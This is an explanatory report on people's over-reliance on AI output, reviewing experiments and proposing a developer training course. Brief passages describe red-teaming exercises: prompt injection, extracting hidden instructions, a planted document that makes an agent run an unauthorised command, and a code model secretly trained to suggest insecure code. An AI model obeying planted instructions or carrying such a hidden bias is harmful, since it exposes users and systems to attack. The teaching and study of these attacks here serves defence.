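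The researchers also tried showing the advice next to the AI's answer during the test. When people who had taken the lessons on photographs saw this advice, they chose the AI's answer 66.5% of the time, but their accuracy was only 79.9%. On the exam questions, people who saw the advice without taking the lessons scored 69.8%, about five points lower than people who had neither, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.101). The advice changed how people worked but showed no sign of improving their answers.

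### Which patterns are worth teaching?

The lessons could have failed with GPT-3.5 because its errors followed no pattern, because the system described the patterns badly, or because the experiment measured the wrong thing. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined each possibility. They began by defining two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

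$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{wrong answers within the pattern}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{wrong answers within the pattern}}{\text{right answers within the pattern}}$$

Coverage measures how much of the problem a lesson could address, and the error ratio measures how strongly a pattern signals an error. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 programming tasks wrong, and a developer is considering two patterns.

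| | "Time zones" | "Hard tasks" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 80 |
| Right answers | 30 | 320 |
| Coverage | 30/100 = 0.30 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Error ratio | 30/30 = 1.0 | 80/320 = 0.25 |
| Tasks to check for each error | 2 | 5 |

"Time zones" is a better lesson than "hard tasks", even though "hard tasks" includes far more of the errors. Suppose the developer had been accepting everything and now stops using the model for tasks that fit the pattern. Avoiding it for time zones lowers the over-reliance rate from 100% to 70%, and the developer gives up only 30 of the 900 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 3%. Avoiding it for hard tasks lowers the over-reliance rate to 20% but gives up 320 right answers, which raises the under-reliance rate to 36%.

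Developers can also easily tell whether a task involves time zones, but they may disagree about whether it is hard, and a person's sense of difficulty is an unreliable guide to where a model fails. Checking all 400 hard tasks could still be worthwhile if checks take little effort and errors do serious harm, but developers hardly need a lesson to know that they should check the difficult parts.

The error ratio that justifies a warning depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum of 0.5, which means the model is wrong on at least one input in three, but note that a lower ratio could justify a warning in medicine.

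By this standard, GPT-3.5 did have patterns worth teaching. Its error ratio was above 0.5 in every mathematics subject in the exam collection that Mozannar and colleagues used. Stringham and colleagues also examined 4,900 school mathematics problems, which the dataset's creators had sorted by required skill. Five skills met the standard for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one skill met it, accounting for 11.2% of its errors.

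Someone learning about GPT-4o would therefore have less to remember, but a lesson on that one skill would leave nearly nine-tenths of the errors unexplained. Newer models in general may pose this problem, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may have few groups of inputs on which it often fails. Grouping the problems in other ways might still reveal patterns that the school skills don't.

The system was weaker at describing the patterns. Stringham and colleagues compared four methods of describing known patterns, and had another language model score each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the 2023 study scored 3.25 at best. A description that scored 3 often left out something important. For example, the method described abstract algebra questions as involving complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which would fit many other questions.

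A simpler method did better in most cases. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the questions that a model had got wrong and asked what the questions had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.17 to 4.47, depending on the model and questions and on whether GPT-4o also saw the model's reasoning. A developer can easily do the same with a list of failed tests, but the answer is only a hypothesis. The developer still needs to test it on new inputs that fit the description, and on similar inputs that don't, before warning colleagues.

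### Can people learn to predict failures?

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether the lessons had taught people something that exam scores didn't show. They gave 20 people the original lessons about GPT-3.5, including the poorly described patterns. Before and after the lessons, the participants looked at the same 20 exam questions and recorded whether they would use the model, would not use it or were uncertain. They didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

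After the lessons, 18 of the 20 made better predictions. The improvement was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0009) and was large compared with the differences between people (d = 0.88). But it varied greatly by subject, as these selected results show.

| Type of question | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Fits none of the patterns | 0.00 | 0.63 |
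| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| School computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| School statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Predictions got worse in anatomy and the last three subjects in the table. The lessons didn't cover moral scenarios, but they did teach that the model was good at sociology. Participants probably thought this applied to moral questions too, because they predicted the model would fail on 16 of those questions before the lessons and only three afterwards. A developer could make the same mistake with a lesson about time zones. If the lesson doesn't cover code that stores a date without a time, developers will guess whether it applies, and they may be more confident than they were without the lesson.

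The overall improvement may also overstate how much better participants became at predicting failures. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the patterns, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as the right response to those. Before the lessons, participants had no reason to think this answer was wanted, and none seem to have given it. The average score on these five questions rose by 0.63, which adds about 0.16 to the average across all 20. The average improvement was 0.20 for participants without a graduate-level background in computer science and 0.11 for the others, so most of it could have come from learning when to answer "uncertain".

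Learning when a lesson doesn't apply is useful, but it is different from knowing when the model will be wrong. According to a caption in the paper, the correct options in the test were those that followed from the lessons. If so, the scores measure how well people applied the lessons, which could be inaccurate.

The study had no control group that took the test twice without lessons, so it can't show how much people would have improved just by considering the same questions again. The researchers personally recruited the participants, who were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. In an earlier attempt, even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six paid online participants to have understood the task. The test also came soon after the lessons and concerned a model that was already old. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that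 engineers would remember such lessons at work or apply them to a current coding agent.

People may also struggle to work out a model's failure patterns for themselves. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, participants studied groups of a model's results and wrote their own descriptions of them. Only half wrote accurate descriptions, and those people then did significantly better at the task than the others. Giving people good descriptions might therefore help those who can't find the patterns alone, although the people who found them may simply have been better at the task.

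### When a correct prediction doesn't help

A person can correctly predict that a model will fail and still have no better answer. In the exam experiments, people who distrusted GPT-3.5 on a question had to choose an answer themselves, and they were usually worse at the exam than the model. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at judging a model's answers but no better at answering the questions.

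The error ratio can show when a warning is useful. If a pattern has an error ratio *r*, the model is right on 1/(1 + *r*) of the inputs that fit it. A person who would be right on a share *h* of those inputs gains by ignoring the model only if

$$h > \frac{1}{1+r}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad r > \frac{1-h}{h}$$

People working alone got 52.8% of the exam questions right. At that level of skill, ignoring the model helps only when the error ratio is above 0.89. Suppose a pattern covers 30 questions, and the model gets 20 right and 10 wrong, an error ratio of 0.5. A person who has correctly learned that the model is weak on this pattern, and therefore ignores it, will get about 16 right, about four fewer than if they had followed the model.

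This calculation wrongly assumes that people are equally good at every subject. Someone who knows statistics well should ignore the model's answers on statistics at a much lower error ratio. But the calculation helps explain why predicting the model's failures better doesn't necessarily improve joint accuracy, the share of right answers that the person and the model reach together. Stringham and colleagues therefore propose judging lessons by how well people predict those failures. That is reasonable for studying what people have learned, but a team that wants fewer bugs still has to measure how many it has.

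A warning can often help programmers more than exam candidates, because programmers can check the code as well as use or reject it. In the invented example, half of the time-zone answers are wrong. If a 15-minute reading catches 60% of errors and a missed error wastes ten hours, as assumed earlier, reading one of these answers saves three hours on average. Developers can do this even if they are no better than the model at writing time-zone code, as long as they can find its mistakes. It is therefore better to teach them to check time-zone code against known dates than to teach them not to use the model for it.

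A more general lesson might cover how models work and how accurate they are, without describing particular failures. The 2023 experiments can't show the effect of such a lesson, because every group, including the comparison groups, read the card with general information about the AI. The experiments tested only what lessons about particular patterns added to that card.

### Making people decide first

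A tool can also prompt people to think when they make a decision. Researchers call such a feature a cognitive forcing function, and examples in hospitals include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research suggesting that these features improve diagnosis more than courses that teach clinicians about errors in reasoning. Those courses covered clinicians' own thinking, though, not the failures of a particular tool.

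Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation and an explanation immediately. Those given a forcing function had to decide before they saw the recommendation, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. A comparison group worked without AI.

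When the AI recommended the wrong ingredient, people who saw the recommendation from the start followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing functions, this fell to 48% (p = 0.003). The share who picked the right ingredient in these cases rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% for people without AI. The forcing functions therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes.

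But accuracy over all the meals was almost the same, at 56% when people saw the recommendation immediately and 57% with the forcing functions. The published averages imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, with accuracy falling from about 72% to about 67%. For every 100 meals, the forcing functions produced about five more right answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and the drop where the AI was right could be due to chance.

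Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Rejecting a good suggestion may waste ten minutes of a developer's time, while accepting a security flaw may do the company much more harm. In that case, a tool that leads developers to make more of the first mistake and fewer of the second is useful even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. For everyday code with good tests, the same tool might only slow people down.

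The experiment provides little support for deciding first in particular. Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing functions in their main analysis and found no significant differences among them. When they counted the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People found the system more complex with forcing functions, and the more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses features by user preference could therefore remove the ones that help. The forcing functions also helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who may already be the most inclined to check the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that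 too much interruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

In programming, deciding first would literally mean writing the code before seeing the assistant's version, which would remove most of the reason to have an assistant. It would be less work to write down a few expected results, or the main steps of a solution, before asking. A developer who has decided that an order of exactly £100 gets no discount is more likely to notice code that gives one. The meal experiment didn't test this, and choosing from a list of ingredients is very different from reviewing a program.

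### Highlighting doubtful code

If a tool could mark the parts of a suggestion most likely to be wrong, developers could check those parts and leave the rest. One way is to highlight tokens to which the model assigned a low probability. But a token can be unlikely without being wrong. For example, a new variable could have dozens of sensible names, so the model may give each of them a low probability.

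Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with one based on how programmers correct code. They first had six people per problem correct suggestions from Codex, an OpenAI model, on short Python problems. They then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. In the main experiment, 30 employees of a large technology company each solved three problems, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none, with up to ten minutes per problem.

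| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Tokens that others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Participants finished significantly faster when the highlights came from other people's corrections than when they came from the model's probabilities. The advantage over no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066). Participants also passed more tests with the correction-based highlights, but this could be chance (p = 0.145). With only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The time limit also makes the results harder to interpret, because 44% of attempts ran out of time with correction-based highlights, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

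The highlights based on corrections did direct people's attention. Participants left 35.3% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 53.5% when the same tokens had no highlight. Highlighting the tokens the model considered unlikely made almost no difference (73.9% unchanged with highlights, 76.8% without). One participant complained that there were so many of these highlights that they were just noise.

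On average, participants did not seem to pay less attention to the rest of the code when the tool highlighted likely corrections. By a rough calculation, they changed about 13% of the remaining tokens with or without these highlights. One problem gives some reason for concern, though. The tool highlighted an extra "0", and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests but left a mistake in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with these highlights made that mistake, as did two of the 11 with no highlights. The three submitted their faulty code after 6.8 minutes on average, and the two after 7.5. These numbers are far too small to support a conclusion, but a developer who treats the highlights as a full list of faults could easily miss one elsewhere.

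The researchers had already watched people repair exactly the same code, which also gave the better method an advantage no ordinary tool would have. A company could try to predict corrections from records of how developers edit other suggestions, but those predictions would be less accurate. If developers often leave a security flaw in place, a tool trained on those records would also learn not to highlight it.

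The experiment tested whether highlights helped people find and repair faults more efficiently, which isn't a direct measure of over-reliance. People seemed to work faster with highlights, but the experiment didn't establish that they left fewer errors behind. Every suggestion contained a fault, so the experiment also can't show how often highlights would lead people to reject correct code or waste time checking it.

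### Explanations that depend on trust

An explanation that supports an AI's answer may help someone who trusts the AI too little but mislead someone who trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore changed the explanation according to the user's trust. In their experiments, people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. Afterwards they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

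These ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These rates cover only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, so they aren't comparable with those from the meal experiment.

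The adapted explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer when the user's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but in one, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Half of them received the adapted explanations.

| Measure | Trust rating | No explanations | Adapted explanations |
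|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers right | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The share of right answers rose, so the explanations seem to have done more than make people use the model less. Srinivasan and Thomason don't give a significance test with these figures, but they did find that with a simulated AI, giving reasons against its answer when trust was high significantly reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Giving those reasons every time generally helped less, perhaps because people stopped considering them carefully. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, even though it gave people no new information.

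The 56.4% and 42.4% describe answers that people gave while their trust was high, rather than two fixed groups of trusting users. One person could contribute many answers and another none. The explanations may also have changed people's trust, and therefore which answers the researchers counted in each row. Although the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions of the tool, this comparison is less clean than one between two randomly chosen groups of people.

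The science questions also had only two options, so anyone who realised that the model was wrong knew the right answer. A developer who doubts a function still has to find and fix the fault. Reasons why the code might be wrong could help if they pointed to a particular line or input, but a general warning probably wouldn't. If a developer distrusts an assistant because it is bad at the task, persuasive reasons in favour of its answer could lead them to accept more errors.

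A coding assistant would also need to know how much the developer trusts it. In the experiments, people reported their trust after each question, once they had learned whether the AI was right. Developers often don't find out whether a suggestion was right until much later, and few would want to rate the tool each time they used it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's previous interactions with the AI. The best correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust, and none could reliably identify when trust was very high or very low.

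## What should a course for developers contain?

In small experiments, teaching people about a model's failures has helped them predict those failures. At work, developers also have to find failures that nobody has listed, and check output when a deadline is near. Existing courses teach parts of this. Their descriptions show what developers can learn today, but not whether the lessons change how anyone works.

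### Courses on offer now

DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, offers *Red Teaming LLM Applications*, a short course for beginners who know some Python. SecAppDev's *Attacking and Defending LLMs* was a one-day workshop for developers, held in June 2026. OffSec's *LLM Red Teaming* is much longer but is mainly for security staff such as penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems.

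| Course | Length | Content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming LLM Applications* | 1 hour 19 minutes | Seven videos, five with code, on attacking chatbots by hand and with automatic tools | Ten-minute quiz for paying members |
| SecAppDev | One day | Prompt injection, risks from documents the model reads, defences, monitoring | None mentioned |
| OffSec | 30 hours in six modules | Mapping a system, prompt injection, unsafe output, supply-chain attacks | Badge |

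None of these descriptions includes what learners did afterwards. *Red Teaming LLM Applications* is also on Coursera, where 3,730 people had enrolled and the average rating was 4.8 out of 5, from 56 reviews. The reviewers evidently liked the course, but the rating doesn't measure whether they went on to test their own products.

All three courses are mostly about attacks. SecAppDev also listed a one-day workshop for developers who want to supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They learn to turn requests into written plans, and to review architecture, security and quality before they accept the code. The workshop's description doesn't include a test of whether they catch more faults afterwards.

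University courses include more practice. In *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025), students attack a review site with prompt injection and make applications reveal their hidden instructions. They also plant a document that causes an agent to run an unauthorised command. *Beyond AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a master's module in which students find flaws in code they didn't write, compare at least two ways to fix them, and learn to recognise when an AI suggestion adds a new risk. *Harnessing Hype to Teach Empirical Thinking* (2026) describes a course in which students design their own experiments on coding assistants, for example to test whether one style of prompt produces more correct code than another.

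### What classroom studies measured

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent exercise, which used planted faults and involved 917 students on an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students had a week to solve at least two of five tasks for credit. They wrote a prompt, GPT-4o-mini produced code, and the software ran hidden tests on it. If the code passed, the model wrote five faulty versions, and the student received the first one that compiled but failed the tests. One planted fault counted every negative number twice.

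When the first code a student received for a task had a planted fault, 68% of students edited the code themselves. When it had one of the model's own mistakes, 45% did, and more of them rewrote the prompt. The student's next step solved the problem 90% of the time after a planted fault and 51% of the time after the model's own mistake. Pădurean and colleagues don't conclude that planting faults made students better at repair. They planted faults only in code that was already correct, so those faults needed smaller repairs, typically about four characters.

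The exercise gave students practice in repairing code, but it hardly tested over-reliance. Students could see from the test results that the code was wrong, so they only had to find where. They also knew from the start that the model was likely to make mistakes. Only about 7% of its replies contained correct code, so a student who assumed that every reply was wrong would nearly always have been right. The study had no control group or later test, both of which Pădurean and colleagues recommend for future work.

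Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aware but Unprepared*, came closer to measuring what students do when nothing looks wrong. They gave 61 security students two tasks and a small code model secretly trained to suggest insecure code. The model suggested an outdated method for the first task, encrypting data. For the second, running system commands, it suggested a setting that can let an attacker add commands. Neither task mentioned security, and both suggestions ran without errors.

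Of the 61 students, 58 submitted the insecure encryption and 60 submitted the insecure command setting. Before the tasks, 31 students had said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them still submitted the insecure encryption. Two of the three who avoided it had asked for a secure method in their prompt, so only one rejected the insecure suggestion after seeing it. The study had no comparison group working without the model, so some students might have made the same mistakes unaided.

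The researchers then revealed the deception and sent each student a report on the flaws. Among the 21 students whose answers they could match, the number who distrusted the security of AI-generated code rose from 10 to 15. But distrust had done very little to protect students in the tasks, so the increase is weak evidence that they would do better next time. Park and colleagues didn't test them again.

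An exercise may not need to use a student's own code. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) randomly assigned 71 students to see either a vulnerability planted in their own project or a textbook example of the same flaw. Students liked the personal examples, but the two groups' ratings of what they had learned didn't differ significantly. The study didn't test whether students could find a flaw, but on a five-point scale they rated their understanding at 4.27 with their own code and 4.40 with the textbook example.

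*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) did have a control group and observed behaviour, though its participants were much younger. It found that middle-school pupils who took a short AI workshop accepted fewer vague prompts during a science task, asked more follow-up questions, and had modestly better final performance. But overall they were only slightly better than the control group at distinguishing vague prompts from well-specified ones, so part of the change may have been a greater readiness to reject any prompt.

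Some students set their own limits on AI use. *Managing AI dependency* (Harlan, Ly and Tsai, 2026) reports on eight months of interviews and surveys at the University of California, Berkeley, for DORA, a Google research programme on software development. Some students tried a problem before asking AI, checked code line by line, or alternated between working with and without AI. Others stayed on free plans to avoid overusing stronger models. They might rely on AI less as a result, but a weaker model will probably make more mistakes.

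These are the students' own accounts, and students may describe themselves as more careful than they are when a deadline is close. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites research in which reported AI use differed from actual use, and in which novices used AI less for checking than for any other purpose. Trying a problem before turning to AI is still a sensible habit for a course to teach.

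### A proposal for six sessions

The course proposed below is based on the evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Each session lasts two hours. Participants use the models and tools they use at work, and keep their results for the testing plan they write at the end.

| Session | Exercise | Error it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict | Estimate the chance that a model will solve each of 30 tasks, then run them | Judging a model by one good run or by how hard a task looks |
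| 2. Vary | Change one feature of a successful request at a time until the model fails | Testing only the inputs that come to mind |
| 3. Grade | Grade 40 answers in pairs, then measure an automatic judge | Treating a model's verdict, or one's own, as certain |
| 4. Review | Accept, reject or repair 20 code changes, some correct and some faulty | Accepting code because it runs, or rejecting it on suspicion alone |
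| 5. Attack | Misuse a practice application, then repair it | Expecting users to cooperate and the model to obey its prompt |
| 6. Plan | Write a testing plan for one's own product | Checking everything equally, or checking only when there is time |

For the prediction session, the instructor prepares tasks with known answers. Participants record their estimates before anyone runs the model, and then run each task five times. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between the estimated probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

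$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Suppose the model always solves 21 of the 30 tasks and always fails the other nine. A participant who estimates 90% for every task scores 0.25, and one who estimates 70% for every task scores 0.21. An estimate of 70% throughout is right on average but doesn't help anyone decide which output to check. Another participant gives 95% to 20 tasks, of which the model solves 19, and 20% to the other ten, of which it solves two. This participant scores 0.085.

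In the session on varying inputs, participants get a list of model abilities to test, because such a list seemed to account for most of the extra bugs people found in the CheckList experiment. Each pair then writes a one-sentence description of when the model fails. Another pair tests the description on ten new inputs that fit it and ten similar ones that don't. If the model fails about equally often on both, the description isn't much use as a warning, even if it sounds plausible.

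The instructor chooses the 40 answers for grading so that half are right. Participants grade them separately, discuss their disagreements, and compare their final grades with those of a language model judge. If the judge rejects 16 of the 20 wrong answers, it has caught 80% of the errors in this set, but with so few wrong answers, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

Including correct code matters most in the review session. If 18 of 20 changes are faulty, a participant who rejects everything is right 90% of the time and learns that being suspicious works. The course therefore uses ten correct changes and ten faulty ones, without telling participants how many there are of each. Anyone who rejects a change must identify the faulty line or give an input that makes the code fail. At least half of the faults should pass the tests that come with the code, unlike the faults in the Auckland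 exercise.

If half the changes in a set are faulty, participants may come to expect far more errors than they will meet at work. A second set, with only two faulty changes in 20, would give them practice at staying alert when most checks find nothing. They should write down some expected results before reading each change, as some of the Berkeley students do when they try a problem first.

The practice application could be the cottage company's booking assistant, with invented customers and no connection to real systems. Participants take turns playing a dishonest customer, a cottage owner who plants instructions, and an honest customer with two bookings. They need to practise these roles because the educators who built their own chatbots had tried only about a quarter of the adversarial uses that later occurred. Each pair then fixes one weakness in code and repeats the attack along with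 a set of ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses every refund fails the exercise.

In the last session, each participant writes a test plan for their product. It covers which errors would do the most harm, how they will recognise a right answer, how many inputs they will test, when they will run the tests again, and what they will leave unchecked. A colleague then tries to think of a serious failure that the plan would miss. The participant's manager should attend, because a developer who knows the risks may still skip checks if nobody allows time for them or if someone else bears the loss.

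### How to evaluate the course

A company can evaluate the course by randomly assigning half of its teams to take it now and half to take it later. Assigning whole teams makes participants less likely to pass the lessons on to the comparison group. A third group could spend the same 12 hours reviewing code with feedback but no lessons. Practice with feedback may have produced much of the improvement in the experiment with blurred photographs, and it would be simpler to provide than the full course.

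Everyone then reviews the same 40 unseen changes, 20 correct and 20 faulty. The table shows invented average results for people without training and for people who took one of two versions of the course.

| Measure | No course | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes accepted (of 20) | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Correct changes rejected (of 20) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 40% | 40% |
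| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Right decisions (of 40) | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| Hours spent | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Faults found per hour | 2 | 3 | 2 |

People who took Version A find the most faults per hour, but they make no more correct decisions than untrained people because they reject more of everything. Version B improves people's judgement, although they take longer. Whether the extra two hours are worthwhile depends on how much harm the four additional faults would have done.

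A small trial can easily miss a useful effect. If the over-reliance rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between developers, a trial needs about 16 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point fall in the rate, and about 63 for a 10-point fall. Because the company assigns whole teams, the trial needs more people if teammates tend to perform alike.

The benefit also has to last long enough to save at least as much time as the course takes. Suppose a developer reviews 20 changes a week, 5% of them contain an error, and each missed error wastes ten hours. The developer then sees an average of one error a week. If the course raises the share of errors the developer catches from 60% to 70%, it saves an average of one hour a week, so it takes 12 weeks to make up for the 12 hours the developer spent on it. If the effect disappears after a month, the course will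 have taken more time than it saved.

A retest after about six months should include the comparison teams, which would have to wait until then for their course. It should use new tasks and output from a newer model. Everyone should also review new planted faults of the original kinds, because otherwise a poor result could mean either that people had forgotten the course or that the new model's errors were harder to spot. If the new model makes few mistakes, the company will have to plant more faults to measure the over-reliance rate.

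These tests would show what developers can do when they know someone is assessing them. To learn what they do at work, the company could tell them that it may occasionally plant harmless faults in ordinary changes, and then do so. Before release, it would remove any they missed. Similarly, Park and colleagues didn't mention security in their tasks, to see whether students would look for flaws without being asked.

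### Why lists of failures go out of date

A list of a model's failures describes one model, used in one way, at one time. Makers replace their models often, and a company may change its prompt or tools between releases. In the earlier study of failure patterns, five school mathematics skills were worth a warning for GPT-3.5, but only one was for GPT-4o.

An outdated warning can do harm. In the earlier invented example, a model got 30 of 60 time-zone tasks wrong, so a warning about time zones was useful. Suppose its successor gets only three of the 60 wrong. A developer who still refuses to use the model for time zones avoids three wrong answers but gives up 57 right ones. Even reading each answer, which used to save three hours on average, is barely worth the 15 minutes it takes. If the new model has started to mishandle currency conversion, that problem won't be on the old list, and the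 developer may wrongly assume that currency code is safe.

Saved tests stay useful longer than a list of warnings, because the team can rerun them on a new model and delete the warnings that no longer apply. They won't reveal new kinds of failure, so the team also has to repeat the exercise of varying inputs.

Some skills should outlast any particular model. Developers will still need to decide what counts as a right answer, change one feature at a time, judge how much a small sample proves, and limit what an application can do. Knowledge of software should also stay useful. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions in which a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical flaw in access permissions that more senior participants missed. The study attributes such successes to specific security knowledge and deliberate checking habits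 rather than seniority.

That conclusion rests on a few individuals, but *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* cites several supporting studies in which earlier technical experience was a better predictor of who benefited from a language model than familiarity with AI tools. It is still an inference that these skills will carry over to future models, and the retest on a newer model would check it.

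### What EU law asks of employers

Employers in the European Union have a legal duty to support some kind of staff training. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harms. The article has applied since February 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Regulation 2026/1744, which CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, amended it with effect from 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the new duty as a relaxation of the original.

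The amended text appears in *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Organisations that develop or use AI systems must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate those systems for them, such as contractors. Organisations must consider these people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the system, and the people it affects. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

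The duty applies to organisations of every size and in every sector. It would cover the cottage company both because its engineers use a coding assistant and because it runs a booking assistant for customers. The law doesn't prescribe a particular course, certificate or AI officer, but the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the amendment, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. It is less clear how far that advice applies to the relaxed duty.

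The six-session course would very probably count as a suitable measure for developers under Article 4. Something much shorter might also count, because the article doesn't require employers to test whether staff accept fewer wrong outputs. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping records of the training, evaluating it regularly and updating it as systems change. An employer could include the course's evaluation results in those records. The agency also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if harm results.
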